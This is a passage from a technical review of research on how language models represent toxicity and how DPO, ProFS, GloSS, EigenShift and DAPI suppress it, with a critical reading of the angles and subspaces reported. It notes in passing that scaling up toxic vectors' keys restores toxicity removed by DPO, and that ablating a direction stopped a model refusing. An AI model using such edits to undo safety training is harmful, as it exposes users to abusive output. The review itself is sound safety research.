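The experiment on GPT-2's output doesn't separate the types either. Lee and colleagues had the model continue the 1,199 challenge prompts while they subtracted a multiple of one vector from the last layer's activations. The average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245 with the probe's weights, 0.268 with the first basis vector and 0.305 with value vector 770. All three vectors promote swearwords, and the score measures only general toxicity. A test of selective control could subtract vector 771 and check whether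 expressions of contempt became rarer while swearing did not.

### How preference training reduces toxicity

Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens to the toxic vectors when developers train a model to be less toxic. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt. DPO makes the preferred continuation more likely and the other less likely, each relative to the original model.

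They made 24,576 such pairs from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the harmless continuation normally. For the toxic one, they adjusted GPT-2's activations as it wrote to raise the toxicity probe's estimate. After training on about 6,000 pairs, the model's toxicity score was 0.208.

DPO had barely changed the toxic value vectors, and all the model's weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original versions. However, many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream away from the keys of the toxic vectors, so the layers added less of those vectors. To test this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic vectors by ten, which makes the vectors easier to trigger. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458. They concluded that DPO bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text but doesn't remove it.

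Later work found that the toxic vectors account for only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models before DPO and set the weights *m*ᵢ of the 256 most toxic value vectors to their average values after DPO, changing nothing else. This reproduced 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

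The rest came from small shifts across all the value vectors. After DPO, 52% to 58% of the vectors contributed less to the probe's direction, and the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues divided the vectors that contributed less into four groups, by whether they pointed towards or away from the probe's direction and whether their original weight was positive or negative. Setting all four groups to their post-DPO values reduced toxicity more than DPO itself in GPT-2 and Mistral, and achieved most of DPO's reduction in Llama and Gemma.

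All of these measurements use a single probe direction. Yang and colleagues also changed the weights *m*ᵢ directly, based on each value vector's alignment with that direction, and matched or beat DPO's toxicity score in all four models. One direction is therefore enough to imitate DPO's effect on general toxicity. Insults and threats could still have separate directions, because a component shared by those directions would produce the same result.

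### ProFS: a subspace for each layer

If thousands of value vectors contribute to toxicity, it may be more effective to remove a region of activation space than to remove individual vectors. ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) does this by editing the weights once, without any training. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, introduced the method, and the ICLR conference published it in 2025. For each layer, it has five steps:

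1. Collect pairs of toxic and harmless sentences. Uppaal and colleagues used 500 of the pairs that Lee and colleagues had made.
2. Subtract the harmless sentence's activation from the toxic sentence's activation in each pair. The differences form the rows of a matrix *T*. Anything the two sentences have in common, such as their topic, should mostly cancel.
3. Centre the differences by removing their component along μ, the average activation of the harmless sentences. The top tokens of μ are commas and words like "the" and "and", which the model needs for ordinary writing.
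4. Apply singular value decomposition to *T* and keep the first *k* directions.
5. Project these directions out of the layer's value vectors, so that its feed-forward part can no longer add anything along them.

Uppaal and colleagues justify these steps with a simple model of the activations. A toxic sentence's activation is the sum of a multiple of μ, a toxic component *Bf*, a context component, and noise. The columns of *B* are the toxic directions, and *f* gives the amount of each in the sentence. The harmless sentence has the same context component but no toxic one. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the context component, and centring removes μ, which leaves the toxic component and noise.

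In GPT-2 Medium, ProFS reduced the average toxicity score on the challenge prompts from 0.480 to 0.268. DPO reduced it only to 0.364, although it used 2,000 pairs. These scores come from Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw data, so they are not comparable with the Perspective scores above. ProFS raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 29.7 to 32.5. Without centring, toxicity fell to 0.099, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

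Uppaal and colleagues interpreted the leading directions by their top tokens. At layer 14 of GPT-2, the first direction promotes strong swearwords and the second promotes milder language such as "damn" and "stupid", along with "really" and "kinda". The third ("disclaimer", "statement") and fourth ("nation", "globalization", "empire") look like general topics. At layer 16, the third direction also looks toxic, though its top tokens mix words for genitals and rape with "illegally", "nearby" and "adjoining".

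Uppaal and colleagues made the final choice of *k*, the number of directions that ProFS removes, by testing which value worked best, so *k* is not a count of types of toxicity. They used *k* = 2 for GPT-2 and *k* = 10 for the larger models. A statistical estimate, which they had capped at 10 in advance, gave 2 or 3 for most layers and sometimes 4 or 5. With *k* = 2, the sexual direction at layer 16 remains in the model.

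The directions need not correspond to types either, as the sheet-of-paper example shows. Suppose one insult differs from neutral by (3, 1) and one threat by (1, 3), leaving out the centring for now. The decomposition depends only on *T*ᵀ*T*, which has rows (10, 6) and (6, 10). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 16, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 4. The first direction is what insults and threats have in common, and it captures 80% of the squared length. The second is the contrast between them. Neither direction matches the insult arrow or the threat arrow. Singular value decomposition always produces directions at right angles, even though the original arrows here have a cosine of 0.6.

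The result also depends on the mix of comments. With three insults for every threat, the first direction turns from (1, 1) to about (1, 0.53), much closer to the insult arrow. A leading "toxic" direction may therefore mostly represent insults, the more common type.

Centring can remove part of the toxicity. On the sheet, the neutral centre lies on the diagonal, so centring would remove the diagonal and leave only the contrast between insults and threats. In a real model, centring removes at most one dimension, but that dimension could matter.

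More data wouldn't identify the types. In Uppaal and colleagues' model, we can replace the columns of *B* with any other directions that span the same subspace and adjust *f* so that *Bf*, and therefore the activations, stay the same. Even if the columns of *B* were an insult direction and a threat direction, the decomposition could recover only the plane that contains them.

ProFS also hardly depends on which sentence in a pair is labeled toxic. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels in half of the pairs, its toxicity score changed only from 0.268 to 0.282. The same swap raised DPO's score to 0.514, which is worse than the untrained model's. Swapping the labels turns a difference *t* into −*t*, but *T*ᵀ*T* is a sum of products *tt*ᵀ, in which the two minus signs cancel. ProFS therefore finds the directions along which the paired sentences differ most, whether or not they involve toxicity,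 which explains why topics such as disclaimers and nations appear among the leading directions.

### GloSS: one subspace for the whole model

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, argue that neither individual toxic vectors nor a separate subspace for each layer describes toxicity well. When they set the weights of the 500 most toxic value vectors to zero, toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. They conclude that combinations of the remaining vectors can recreate the toxic content.

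This is plausible, because 500 vectors are only about 0.5% of the value vectors in GPT-2. Each layer has four times as many value vectors as dimensions, so the remaining vectors can almost certainly still combine to produce any direction. The sign of a vector's weight also matters, because Duan and colleagues found value vectors that point away from the toxicity probe and promote harmless words, but promote swearwords when their weight is negative. The result is also compatible with Lee and colleagues' earlier success in subtracting a single vector. They subtracted a large multiple of it at the last layer, which makes swearwords less likely no matter which value vectors promoted them.

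Duan and colleagues then repeated the first four steps of ProFS at every layer and examined the leading directions. In Qwen3-0.6B, the directions from layers 21 and 22 promote swearwords, while the one from layer 12 promotes words like "ratified" and the one from the last layer promotes "Conference" and "Broadcasting". Some directions, such as those from layers 20 and 21, are almost identical, while others have much lower cosine similarity. Duan and colleagues interpret this as evidence of several distinct toxic directions across the model.

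Low cosines are weak evidence for that, since a direction that promotes "Conference" should differ from one that promotes swearwords even if toxicity has only one dimension. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, contains a more informative comparison. The five directions in GPT-2 with the most toxic token lists come from five different layers, and their cosines with one another are close to 1. This looks more like a single direction that many layers share.

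Duan and colleagues also tried to show that the toxic directions are the same across layers. They took a toxic direction *d* from a middle layer, added 100*d* to the average activation *x* at the first and last layers, and found that the top tokens changed from harmless words to swearwords. However, a token's score for *x* + 100*d* is its score for *x* plus 100 times its score for *d*. With such a large multiple, the top tokens of *d* can dominate at any layer, whether or not that layer uses *d*.

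GloSS (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression) takes several leading directions from each layer, scores each direction by the share of its top tokens that appear on a list of bad words, and keeps those that score well above average. It then combines the remaining directions across layers and reduces them to a few principal components, which are again orthogonal by construction. It projects these components out of the feed-forward weights from a chosen layer upwards.

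The table gives average toxicity on the challenge prompts. For the random baseline, Duan and colleagues removed a random subspace orthogonal to the toxic one and with the same number of dimensions.

| Model | Original | ProFS | GloSS | Random subspace | Dimensions removed by GloSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.471 | 0.277 | 0.262 | 0.473 | 12 of 2,560 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.452 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.462 | 8 of 4,096 |
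| Qwen3 14B | 0.469 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.473 | 14 of 5,120 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.458 | 5 of 4,096 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 0.413 | 7 of 4,096 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.414 | 8 of 3,584 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, GloSS reduced toxicity from 0.427 to 0.245, while removing a random subspace reduced it only to 0.413. Removing the random subspace also worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text more, with a perplexity of 12.57 compared with 11.16 for GloSS, so the drop in toxicity is not just a side effect of making the model worse. The dimensions GloSS removes are less than 0.5% of the total in every model, but they have a large and specific effect on toxic output.

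The exact number of dimensions means less, because it depends on the threshold for keeping a direction and on how much variation the principal components must capture. In the 2025 version by Duan and colleagues, the subspace has 4 dimensions in GPT-2 Medium and 45 in Mistral 7B, but Mistral is unlikely to represent ten times as many kinds of toxicity.

The token lists for individual directions seem to support a division into types, but some of the lists are probably attributed to the wrong models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first direction promotes swearwords and the second promotes "male", "female" and words for sexual violence. The 2025 version by Duan and colleagues gives exactly the same two lists for OPT 6.7B. The lists for Gemma 2 9B are likewise identical to the earlier ones for Mistral 7B. Different models are very unlikely to produce the same lists word for word.

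### Several dimensions are not yet several types

These experiments suggest that an effective edit needs several directions. Removing a small subspace works much better than zeroing hundreds of value vectors, and Duan and colleagues found that removing larger subspaces from Qwen3 14B reduced toxicity further but raised perplexity. However, an edit could need several directions even if toxicity had only one dimension, because each estimated direction contains errors.

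Suppose the true toxicity direction *g* has length 1. Each estimate is *g* plus an error of length 1, and the errors are at right angles to *g* and to one another. Removing a single estimated direction then removes only half of the squared length of *g*. The subspace of *n* estimates contains their average, whose error has a squared length of only 1/*n*, so removing the subspace removes a share of

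1 / (1 + 1/*n*) = *n* / (*n* + 1)

With seven estimates, this is 7/8. Removing seven dimensions would therefore work much better than removing one, even though there is only one direction to find. The sexual direction that Uppaal and colleagues found at layer 16 is harder to explain as this kind of error, because its top tokens form a recognisable group of their own.

Even so, nobody has matched these directions to labelled types of toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues and Duan and colleagues reported only general toxicity scores and never compared their directions with Jigsaw's labels for insults, threats or identity hate. They could have tested for a match by removing one direction at a time and scoring the output for each type. For example, if removing the sexual direction reduced only sexually explicit output, that would be evidence of selective control. Training a separate probe for each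 label is another way to connect directions with types.

GloSS uses a list of bad words, which makes some types of toxicity hard to find. The threat "I know where you park, and I will be waiting tonight" contains no word that would be on such a list. A direction for threats might promote "waiting", "find" and "tonight", in which case it would score zero and GloSS would discard it before building the subspace. The list does help GloSS find directions that affect the toxicity score, since without it GloSS reduced toxicity in Llama 3.1 8B only to 0.305. Duan and colleagues point out that a classifier's scores or another signal could replace the list.

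ProFS has no such list, but its sentence pairs may have a similar bias. Lee and colleagues produced the toxic sentences by steering GPT-2 towards a probe whose top tokens are obscenities, so the sentences probably contain much more swearing than threats worded without it. Uppaal and colleagues also note that some of the "toxic" sentences are not really toxic. ProFS and GloSS examine only feed-forward weights, so they can't detect a type of toxicity that the model represents mainly through attention.

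### The output layer and its gradients

*Redefining Experts* (Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents EigenShift, which looks for toxic directions in the output layer instead. The method applies singular value decomposition to the matrix *W*, whose rows are the output vectors of all tokens. This gives orthogonal directions *v*ᵢ in activation space, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the direction affects the token scores. A Llama model with 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 such directions.

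For each direction, Shaik and colleagues measure how far activations lie along it just before toxic tokens, and subtract the same average for non-toxic tokens:

Δᵢ = average of *v*ᵢ · *h* before toxic tokens − average of *v*ᵢ · *h* before non-toxic tokens

They select the directions with the highest Δᵢ and shrink their singular values to reduce the directions' influence on the next token. In their main result, toxicity fell by 58% and perplexity rose by 3.62. In a diagram of the method, they give the directions names such as "assert dominance" and "be brutally honest". These names illustrate a hypothesis about what the directions could represent and are not results.

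Finding several toxic directions in this way is not evidence that toxicity has several dimensions. Because the dot product is linear, Δᵢ equals *v*ᵢ · *D*, where *D* is the difference in mean activation before toxic and non-toxic tokens. The values Δᵢ are therefore the coordinates of a single vector, *D*. On the sheet of paper, the diagonal (2, 2) has a coordinate of 2 on both axes, but it's still one arrow. The axes *v*ᵢ come from the output layer's weights alone, so toxic text doesn't affect their directions.

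The method's success also varies between models. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* reports that EigenShift reduced toxicity from 0.504 to 0.346 in Mistral 7B but not in GPT-2 Medium, where the score rose from 0.543 to 0.549.

The same work, from February 2026, proposes a gradient-based subspace to find directions that cause toxic output. The model continues 2,000 toxic prompts, and a classifier scores each continuation, first whole and then with one token masked at a time. A token counts as toxic if masking it lowers the score by more than a fixed amount. For every toxic token *y*, the method computes the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the last activation *h*. This is the direction in which a small change to *h* would increase the probability of *y* fastest. Singular value decomposition of these gradients gives the toxic subspace. The intervention removes part of each activation's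 component in that subspace while the model runs.

The formula for token probabilities shows what these gradients contain:

∇ₕ log *p*(*y*) = γ(*y*) − Σ *p*(*w*) γ(*w*)

The sum runs over all tokens *w* in the vocabulary. Each gradient is the output vector of the toxic token minus the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. The subspace is therefore built largely from the output vectors of words that made continuations toxic. One advantage over a fixed list of bad words is that "waiting" can count as toxic when it is part of a threat. But the directions still summarise which words are involved, and words like "waiting" mostly occur in harmless sentences.

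The intervention reduced toxicity from 0.504 to 0.314 in Mistral 7B, but only from 0.543 to 0.539 in GPT-2 Medium. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* attributes the weak effect in GPT-2 Medium to the limited capacity of small models. That explanation is not very convincing, because ProFS reduced the same model's toxicity from 0.543 to 0.245 in the same comparison, and Lee and colleagues had reduced it by subtracting one vector at the last layer. Small models can evidently have directions that control toxicity, even if this method doesn't find them.

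Combining ProFS with the gradient-based intervention in Mistral 7B reduced toxicity more than either method alone. The toxicity score was 0.348 with ProFS and 0.297 with both. ProFS had therefore left something in the last layer's activations that still made toxic words more likely. It could be a different type of toxicity, or the rest of a type that ProFS only partly removed, and a general toxicity score doesn't separate the two.

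## Five probes for five types of toxicity in GPT-2

Cho and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each type of toxicity in the Jigsaw data and measured the angles between the probes. Their method, DAPI (Domain Adaptive toxicity Probe vector Intervention), subtracts whichever probe best matches the text the model is generating. They compared it with the single toxicity probe of Lee and colleagues. Most of their experiments use GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, 36 layers and 1,280 numbers in each activation.

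### Which comments have which labels

In the Jigsaw competition's training set, raters marked 8,449 comments as obscene, 7,877 as insults, 1,405 as identity hate and 478 as threats. Another 5,707 comments have the label "toxic" but none of these four, and Cho and colleagues treated them as a fifth type, "other".

"Other" is probably not a type in the same sense as the rest. According to TensorFlow's catalogue, a comment gets a label only if a majority of raters assign it. If five raters all call a comment toxic, but two consider it an insult, two a threat and one neither, it counts as toxic without belonging to any specific type. Kumar and colleagues found that people often disagree in this way, so the "other" comments may include many ordinary insults and threats.

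The four specific labels overlap heavily. *Machine Learning to Identify Toxic Comments*, an online analysis of the training set, counts 16,225 comments with at least one label. Of these, 5,707 are "other" comments, and the remaining 10,518 have at least one of the four specific labels. Raters assigned the labels "insult" and "obscene" 16,326 times, so at least 5,808 comments have both, which is at least 74% of the insults and 69% of the obscene comments. The correlation between the two labels across the whole training set is therefore about 0.70 or higher.

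The definitions make some of this overlap almost inevitable. *Hate, Obscenity, and Insults* (2021) applied similar categories to YouTube comments. Under its labelling rules, a comment is obscene if it contains offensive words, and an insult if it directs such words at someone.

Threats are so rare in the Jigsaw comments that their correlation with insults could not exceed 0.24 even if every threat were also an insult, so a low correlation can occur despite a large overlap. In another set of comments with the same categories, from *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022), 25 of the 28 threats are also insults, but only about 1% of the insults are threats. If the Jigsaw threats are similar, most of the threats that a probe learns from are also insults.

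### The angles between the probes

Each probe's input is the activation at the last layer, averaged over all the tokens in a comment. Cho and colleagues trained the probes on 90% of the data. On the remaining 10%, the probes for the four specific types were 76% accurate.

The probes' overall accuracy of 76% doesn't show that they can tell all the types apart. Threats make up only 2.6% of the specific labels, so the probes could reach 76% without recognising any threats. The accuracy for each type would settle this, but Cho and colleagues don't report it.

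The table lists the cosines between the probes. The last column gives the cosines after Cho and colleagues retrained the probes with a penalty on similarity.

| Pair of probes | Cosine without penalty | Cosine with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Insult and obscene | 0.756 | 0.705 |
| Insult and other | 0.458 | 0.441 |
| Insult and identity hate | 0.438 | 0.306 |
| Obscene and other | 0.432 | 0.434 |
| Identity hate and threat | 0.341 | 0.151 |
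| Obscene and identity hate | 0.324 | 0.211 |
| Identity hate and other | 0.254 | 0.228 |
| Insult and threat | 0.251 | 0.020 |
| Obscene and threat | 0.181 | 0.010 |
| Threat and other | 0.154 | 0.008 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Without the penalty, no two probes are at right angles. Cosines between random directions in 1,280 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.028, so the smallest cosine, 0.154, is more than five standard deviations from zero. All ten cosines are positive, as they would be if the types shared a component. That component would have to be stronger in some types than in others, because the cosines vary widely, from 0.15 to 0.76.

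The highest cosine, 0.756 between insults and obscenity, may come largely from comments with both labels. In the earlier double-labelling example, pure insults and pure obscenity were at right angles, but an overlap of one half gave the two labels' average directions a cosine of 0.8. With the larger overlap in the Jigsaw data, that cosine would be 0.95. A probe is less sensitive to overlap than a difference in means, because it is also trained on obscene comments that are not insults. Even so, a cosine of 0.756 is weak evidence that GPT-2 itself represents insults and obscenity similarly.

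The cosines with "other" are more informative because comments in that category, by definition, have none of the four specific labels. Double labelling therefore can't explain why the "other" probe has a cosine of 0.458 with the insult probe and 0.432 with the obscenity probe. The similarity could come from a shared toxicity component or from anything else that distinguishes toxic comments from harmless ones on Wikipedia, such as informal spelling.

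The angles may also depend on how Cho and colleagues trained the probes, which they describe as multi-class classification in one place and multi-label classification in another. In multi-class classification, predictions depend only on the differences between the probes' scores, so adding the same vector to every probe would change the cosines between them without changing any prediction. In multi-label classification, each probe makes a separate yes/no decision, so its direction is meaningful by itself.

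If each probe has length 1, the ten cosines also determine the effective rank. Without the penalty, the top component accounts for half of the total squared length, and four components are needed to reach 95%. The five probes therefore span more than one dimension, although probes can differ in direction even when they detect the same thing.

### What the similarity penalty shows

Cho and colleagues considered the original probes too similar, so they trained new ones to minimise

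total loss = classification loss + 0.01 × Σ |cos(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ)|

where *w*ᵢ is the weight vector of probe *i* and the sum runs over all ten pairs. The classification loss is large when the probes predict the labels badly, and the second term is large when the probes point in similar or opposite directions. Without the absolute value, training could lower the loss by making the probes opposites, with cosines near −1. With it, the lowest possible penalty is at right angles.

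Cho and colleagues write that the absolute value keeps the common toxicity attribute intact. This is doubtful, because a shared component makes cosines positive, so the penalty works against it. The absolute value only prevents probes from pointing away from each other.

The penalty reduced the average cosine from 0.36 to 0.25, while accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. The threat probe changed most. Its cosine fell from 0.251 to 0.020 with the insult probe and from 0.181 to 0.010 with the obscenity probe. Both reduced values are within one standard deviation of the mean for random directions, which is zero.

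Moving the probes to these near-right angles added little to the classification loss. The sum of the ten cosines fell from 3.59 to 2.51, which lowers the penalty term by only 0.011. If training found the minimum in both cases, the classification loss can't have risen by more than 0.011, because otherwise the original probes would have had a lower total loss.

Such a small drop in performance doesn't necessarily mean that threats are a distinct concept in GPT-2. Suppose each activation had only two numbers and the second was always 0. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) would give every comment the same total, and so the same prediction, even though the probes are at right angles. No number in a real activation is always 0, but a space of 1,280 dimensions probably has many directions along which the comments' activations hardly vary. Training can turn a probe towards these directions, which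 reduces its cosines with the other probes without changing its predictions much.

The rarity of threats makes this even easier. Mistakes on only 478 comments add little to the average loss, so training can change the threat probe's direction a lot without raising the loss much. Insults and obscene comments are much more common, and most of them have both labels, so separating those two probes raises the loss more. Their cosine fell only from 0.756 to 0.705. The pattern in the table could therefore reflect the number of comments of each type as much as the way GPT-2 represents them.

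The penalty also raises the effective rank from 4 to 5, even though the model and the comments are the same. GPT-2's activations evidently contain nearly orthogonal directions that classify the comments about equally well. This does not show whether the model uses any of them to process or write toxic text.

### What the probes' top tokens have in common

Vocabulary projection gives a similar picture. The table describes each probe's top tokens.

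| Probe | Top tokens without penalty | Top tokens with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | Swearwords | Swearwords, a racial slur, "dumb", "Stupid", "vomit" |
| Obscene | Swearwords | Swearwords, sexual slang, "smoke" |
| Other | Swearwords, "idiots" | Swearwords, "disgusting", "filthy" |
| Identity hate | "gays", "homosexuals", "homophobia", "Jews" | "homosexuals", "gays", "lesbians", "LGBT" |
| Threat | "murdering", "decap", "oreAnd", "ThumbnailImage" | "kill", "stabbing", "murdering", "deaths", "fatalities" |

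Without the penalty, the top five tokens for insults are the same as those for obscenity and for a single general toxicity probe. Cho and colleagues conclude that some of the probes had mostly captured general toxicity. With the penalty, the lists overlap less. This is partly automatic, because vectors that point in more different directions tend to resemble different tokens. It is more interesting that "kill" and "stabbing" replaced what look like fragments of web code in the threat probe's list, because the penalty doesn't favour any particular words.

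The new lists still reflect word choice more than types of abuse. "Deaths" and "fatalities" are common in news reports, while the threat about the parked car contains no similar words. The identity-hate probe's top tokens are mostly names of groups, which appear in both hateful and respectful sentences.

### Subtracting one probe or several

To reduce toxicity, DAPI takes these steps for every new token:

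1. Average the activations of all the tokens so far, just before the last layer's feed-forward part.
2. Select the probe with the highest cosine similarity to this average. If all the cosines are negative, change nothing.
3. Subtract a multiple of the selected probe from the current token's activation at the last layer.

In the full version, the multiple varies with how much the subtraction would change the model's predictions, and averages 16.8. A simpler version always uses 17.

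On the challenge prompts, DAPI reduced the Perspective toxicity score from 0.415 to 0.089, while the single probe reduced it to 0.224. Perplexity hardly changed with DAPI (18.77 to 18.78) but rose to 20.11 with the single probe. Results were similar for GPT-2 XL, which is about twice as large: toxicity fell from 0.483 to 0.103 with DAPI and to 0.335 with the single probe. DAPI's advantage was smaller on another dataset, FairPrism, where toxicity fell from 0.230 to 0.146 with DAPI and to 0.183 with the single probe.

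Cho and colleagues suspected that a single probe neglects rare types. To test this, they sorted the prompts by type and measured the toxicity of the continuations. They used the simpler version of DAPI for this comparison.

| Type of prompt | No intervention | One probe | Several probes | Reduction from one probe to several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity hate | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 | 56% |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 | 53% |
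| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 | 47% |
| Obscene | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 | 10% |

The single probe reduced toxicity by 47% on insult prompts, 41% on threat prompts and 32% on identity-hate prompts. Cho and colleagues conclude that it worked for the common types but failed for identity hate and threats, though "failed" is too strong given that toxicity still fell for both.

Rarity could explain part of the difference. It affects other classifiers trained on the same data. Saeed, Shahzad and Kamiran (2018), in *Overlapping Toxic Sentiment Classification using Deep Neural Architectures*, trained five neural networks on that data, and the simplest never predicted a threat or identity hate. Their best network found 75% of the toxic comments but only 46% of the threats.

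However, rarity doesn't explain why using several probes helped almost as much with insults as with threats. The training data contain 16 times as many insults as threats, so the single probe should already have handled insults well.

How Cho and colleagues sorted the prompts better explains the difference between insults and obscenity. RealToxicityPrompts has no type labels, so they assigned each prompt to its highest-scoring Perspective attribute. They then put profanity in the insult group, and flirtation and sexually explicit language in the obscene group. The insult group therefore contains the prompts with the most swearing, and three of the five probes have swearwords at the top of their lists. The obscene group contains sexual prompts, which have no dedicated probe because the Jigsaw competition has no label for sexual content.

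The scores in the table also measure general toxicity, not the amount of each type. A continuation full of insults gets a high score on a threat prompt even if it threatens nobody. Cho and colleagues did not test the threat probe by subtracting it alone and scoring the output for each type, so the improvement on threat prompts may not come from that probe.

### Most of the benefit comes from the "other" probe

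Cho and colleagues also removed parts of DAPI one after another, so each version in this table lacks all the parts removed from the versions above it.

| Version of DAPI | Toxicity |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.0892 |
| Fixed multiple instead of a varying one | 0.1398 |
| Also without the similarity penalty | 0.1403 |
| Also without the "other" probe | 0.2742 |

The penalty barely changed toxicity, which was 0.1398 with nearly orthogonal threat and insult probes and 0.1403 with the original ones, whose cosine was 0.251. The probes therefore do not need to be orthogonal to reduce toxicity in general.

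Without the "other" probe, toxicity rose substantially to 0.274, higher than the 0.224 with the single general probe. If GPT-2 wrote toxic text mainly along separate directions for insults, obscenity, identity hate and threats, the four matching probes should have reduced toxicity more than the general probe did.

Cho and colleagues suggest from this result that human categories miss part of toxicity, and that a finer division might work better. But the "other" probe may instead detect toxicity in general. Its training comments are toxic but have no majority for any specific type, and its top tokens are swearwords, like those of the single probe. If so, much of DAPI's success comes from a general direction, and the specific probes add to it.

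A more mundane explanation is that removing any widely applicable probe would weaken DAPI. The method changes nothing when no probe has a positive cosine with the text, which happens more often with fewer probes. The perplexity scores fit this explanation. Without the "other" probe, perplexity was 18.7715, exactly the unmodified model's score, which suggests that DAPI never selected any of the four specific probes on ordinary text.

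DAPI subtracts nothing when all the cosines are negative, and this rule also accounts for part of its advantage over the single probe. When Cho and colleagues removed the rule, so that DAPI always subtracted a probe, toxicity rose from 0.089 to 0.145 and perplexity from 18.78 to 21.90. A fairer test of one direction against several would apply the same rule to the single probe. Choosing the right type seems to matter less, since subtracting a weighted mixture of all five probes, with more weight for those most similar to the text, still reduced toxicity to 0.106.

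The single probe may also have been weak. It was 91% accurate, but calling every comment harmless would be about 90% accurate on data with the same share of toxic comments. Its harmless examples probably included some abuse. Cho and colleagues count 144,277 non-toxic comments, but only 143,346 have no label. The other 931 have at least one specific label, such as "insult", but not the "toxic" label. *One Vector or Many?* (2026), a later steering study that uses the same data, avoids this problem by taking harmless examples only from comments with no labels.

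### Steering the last layer mostly changes words

DAPI can reduce toxicity whether or not GPT-2 itself uses the probes' directions, because it acts on the last layer. Subtracting a probe *w* there makes tokens whose output vectors resemble it less likely, just as adding a toxic value vector makes its tokens more likely. Subtracting the threat probe, for example, makes "kill" and "stabbing" less likely. If DAPI subtracts 17 times *w* and γ(*y*) · *w* is 0.2, token *y* becomes about 30 times less likely relative to a token whose output vector is at right angles to the probe.

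For the same reason, the identity-hate probe may reduce toxicity partly by making the model avoid mentioning gay people or other groups. The toxicity score would fall even if the model only changed the subject.

DAPI was much less effective in earlier layers, where later layers still process the change. Toxicity was 0.356 when Cho and colleagues intervened at layer 1, 0.309 at layer 12 and 0.164 at layer 24. The comparison favours the last layer because they trained the probes there. It may also contain an error, since the diversity scores for the three earlier layers are identical to four decimal places even though the toxicity scores differ widely.

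The results are also open to doubt because Jigsaw collected the labels used to train the probes, and its Perspective API scored the output. A probe that suppresses the words Jigsaw's raters objected to could lower the Perspective score without reducing abuse expressed in other words. Cho and colleagues' human evaluation partly addresses this doubt. Four experts compared continuations of 100 prompts and judged DAPI's to be less toxic more often than those of the unmodified model, the single probe or two other methods. They judged only overall toxicity, so the results by type still depend on Perspective. *One Vector or Many?* reduces this dependence by using several classifiers, including one for offensive tweets and one for ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups.

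### Other evidence that models distinguish the types

An earlier study of larger models seems to show that types of toxicity are easy to distinguish. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2024) describes each comment by seven numbers per layer instead of its full activation, which gives 224 numbers for the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B.

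The numbers measure where a comment's activations lie relative to boundaries in the feed-forward part. Each unit there has a weight vector *k*, and the points *x* with *k* · *x* = 0 form a flat boundary. For each token, Balestriero and colleagues calculated the share of units for which *k* · *x* is positive, and the distance to the nearest boundary, which is the smallest |*k* · *x*| / |*k*|. The seven numbers are the mean, minimum and standard deviation of both quantities over all tokens, plus the maximum of the share.

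The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random comment with a given label than to a random comment without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. With 10% of the training labels, a linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.89 for insults and obscenity, 0.85 for identity hate and 0.76 for threats.

These results show that toxicity can be detected, but not that its types can be told apart, because about 90% of the comments in each comparison are harmless. A score that ranked every toxic comment above every harmless one, but put the toxic comments in random order, couldn't distinguish threats from insults. It would still get an AUC of about 0.95 for threats, because a threat would on average outrank all the harmless comments and half of the other toxic ones. The linear classifier did worse than this for every type.

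With all the labels and a more flexible classifier, the AUC on the competition's test set rose to 0.993 for threats and at least 0.999 for every other label, which is higher than general toxicity alone could produce. Such near-perfect agreement with the labels on new comments is hard to believe, because Balestriero and colleagues list obviously abusive training comments that raters had marked as harmless, and the test labels presumably contain similar mistakes. Even if the results are correct, they don't show separate directions, because the seven numbers are not linear functions of the activations and the classifier is not linear either.

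No later study appears to have repeated Cho and colleagues' measurement of angles between labelled types in a newer model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares directions in models including Llama 3 and Qwen2, but for categories of harmful request, not types of toxic language.

*From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports a failed attempt to find a "concept cone" for toxicity, a region of activation space that several directions span and in which every direction controls the same behaviour. The experimenters used ToxiGen's 274,000 toxic and harmless statements, but they needed one working direction to train the cone and didn't find one. When they ablated the difference in means, the model stopped refusing outright but still didn't write toxic text. A direction from a second method made the output unintelligible. The failure isn't evidence against several toxicity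 directions, because the test required the model to write abuse, which depends on refusal as well as on how the model represents toxic language.

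## How strongly models encode each type of toxicity

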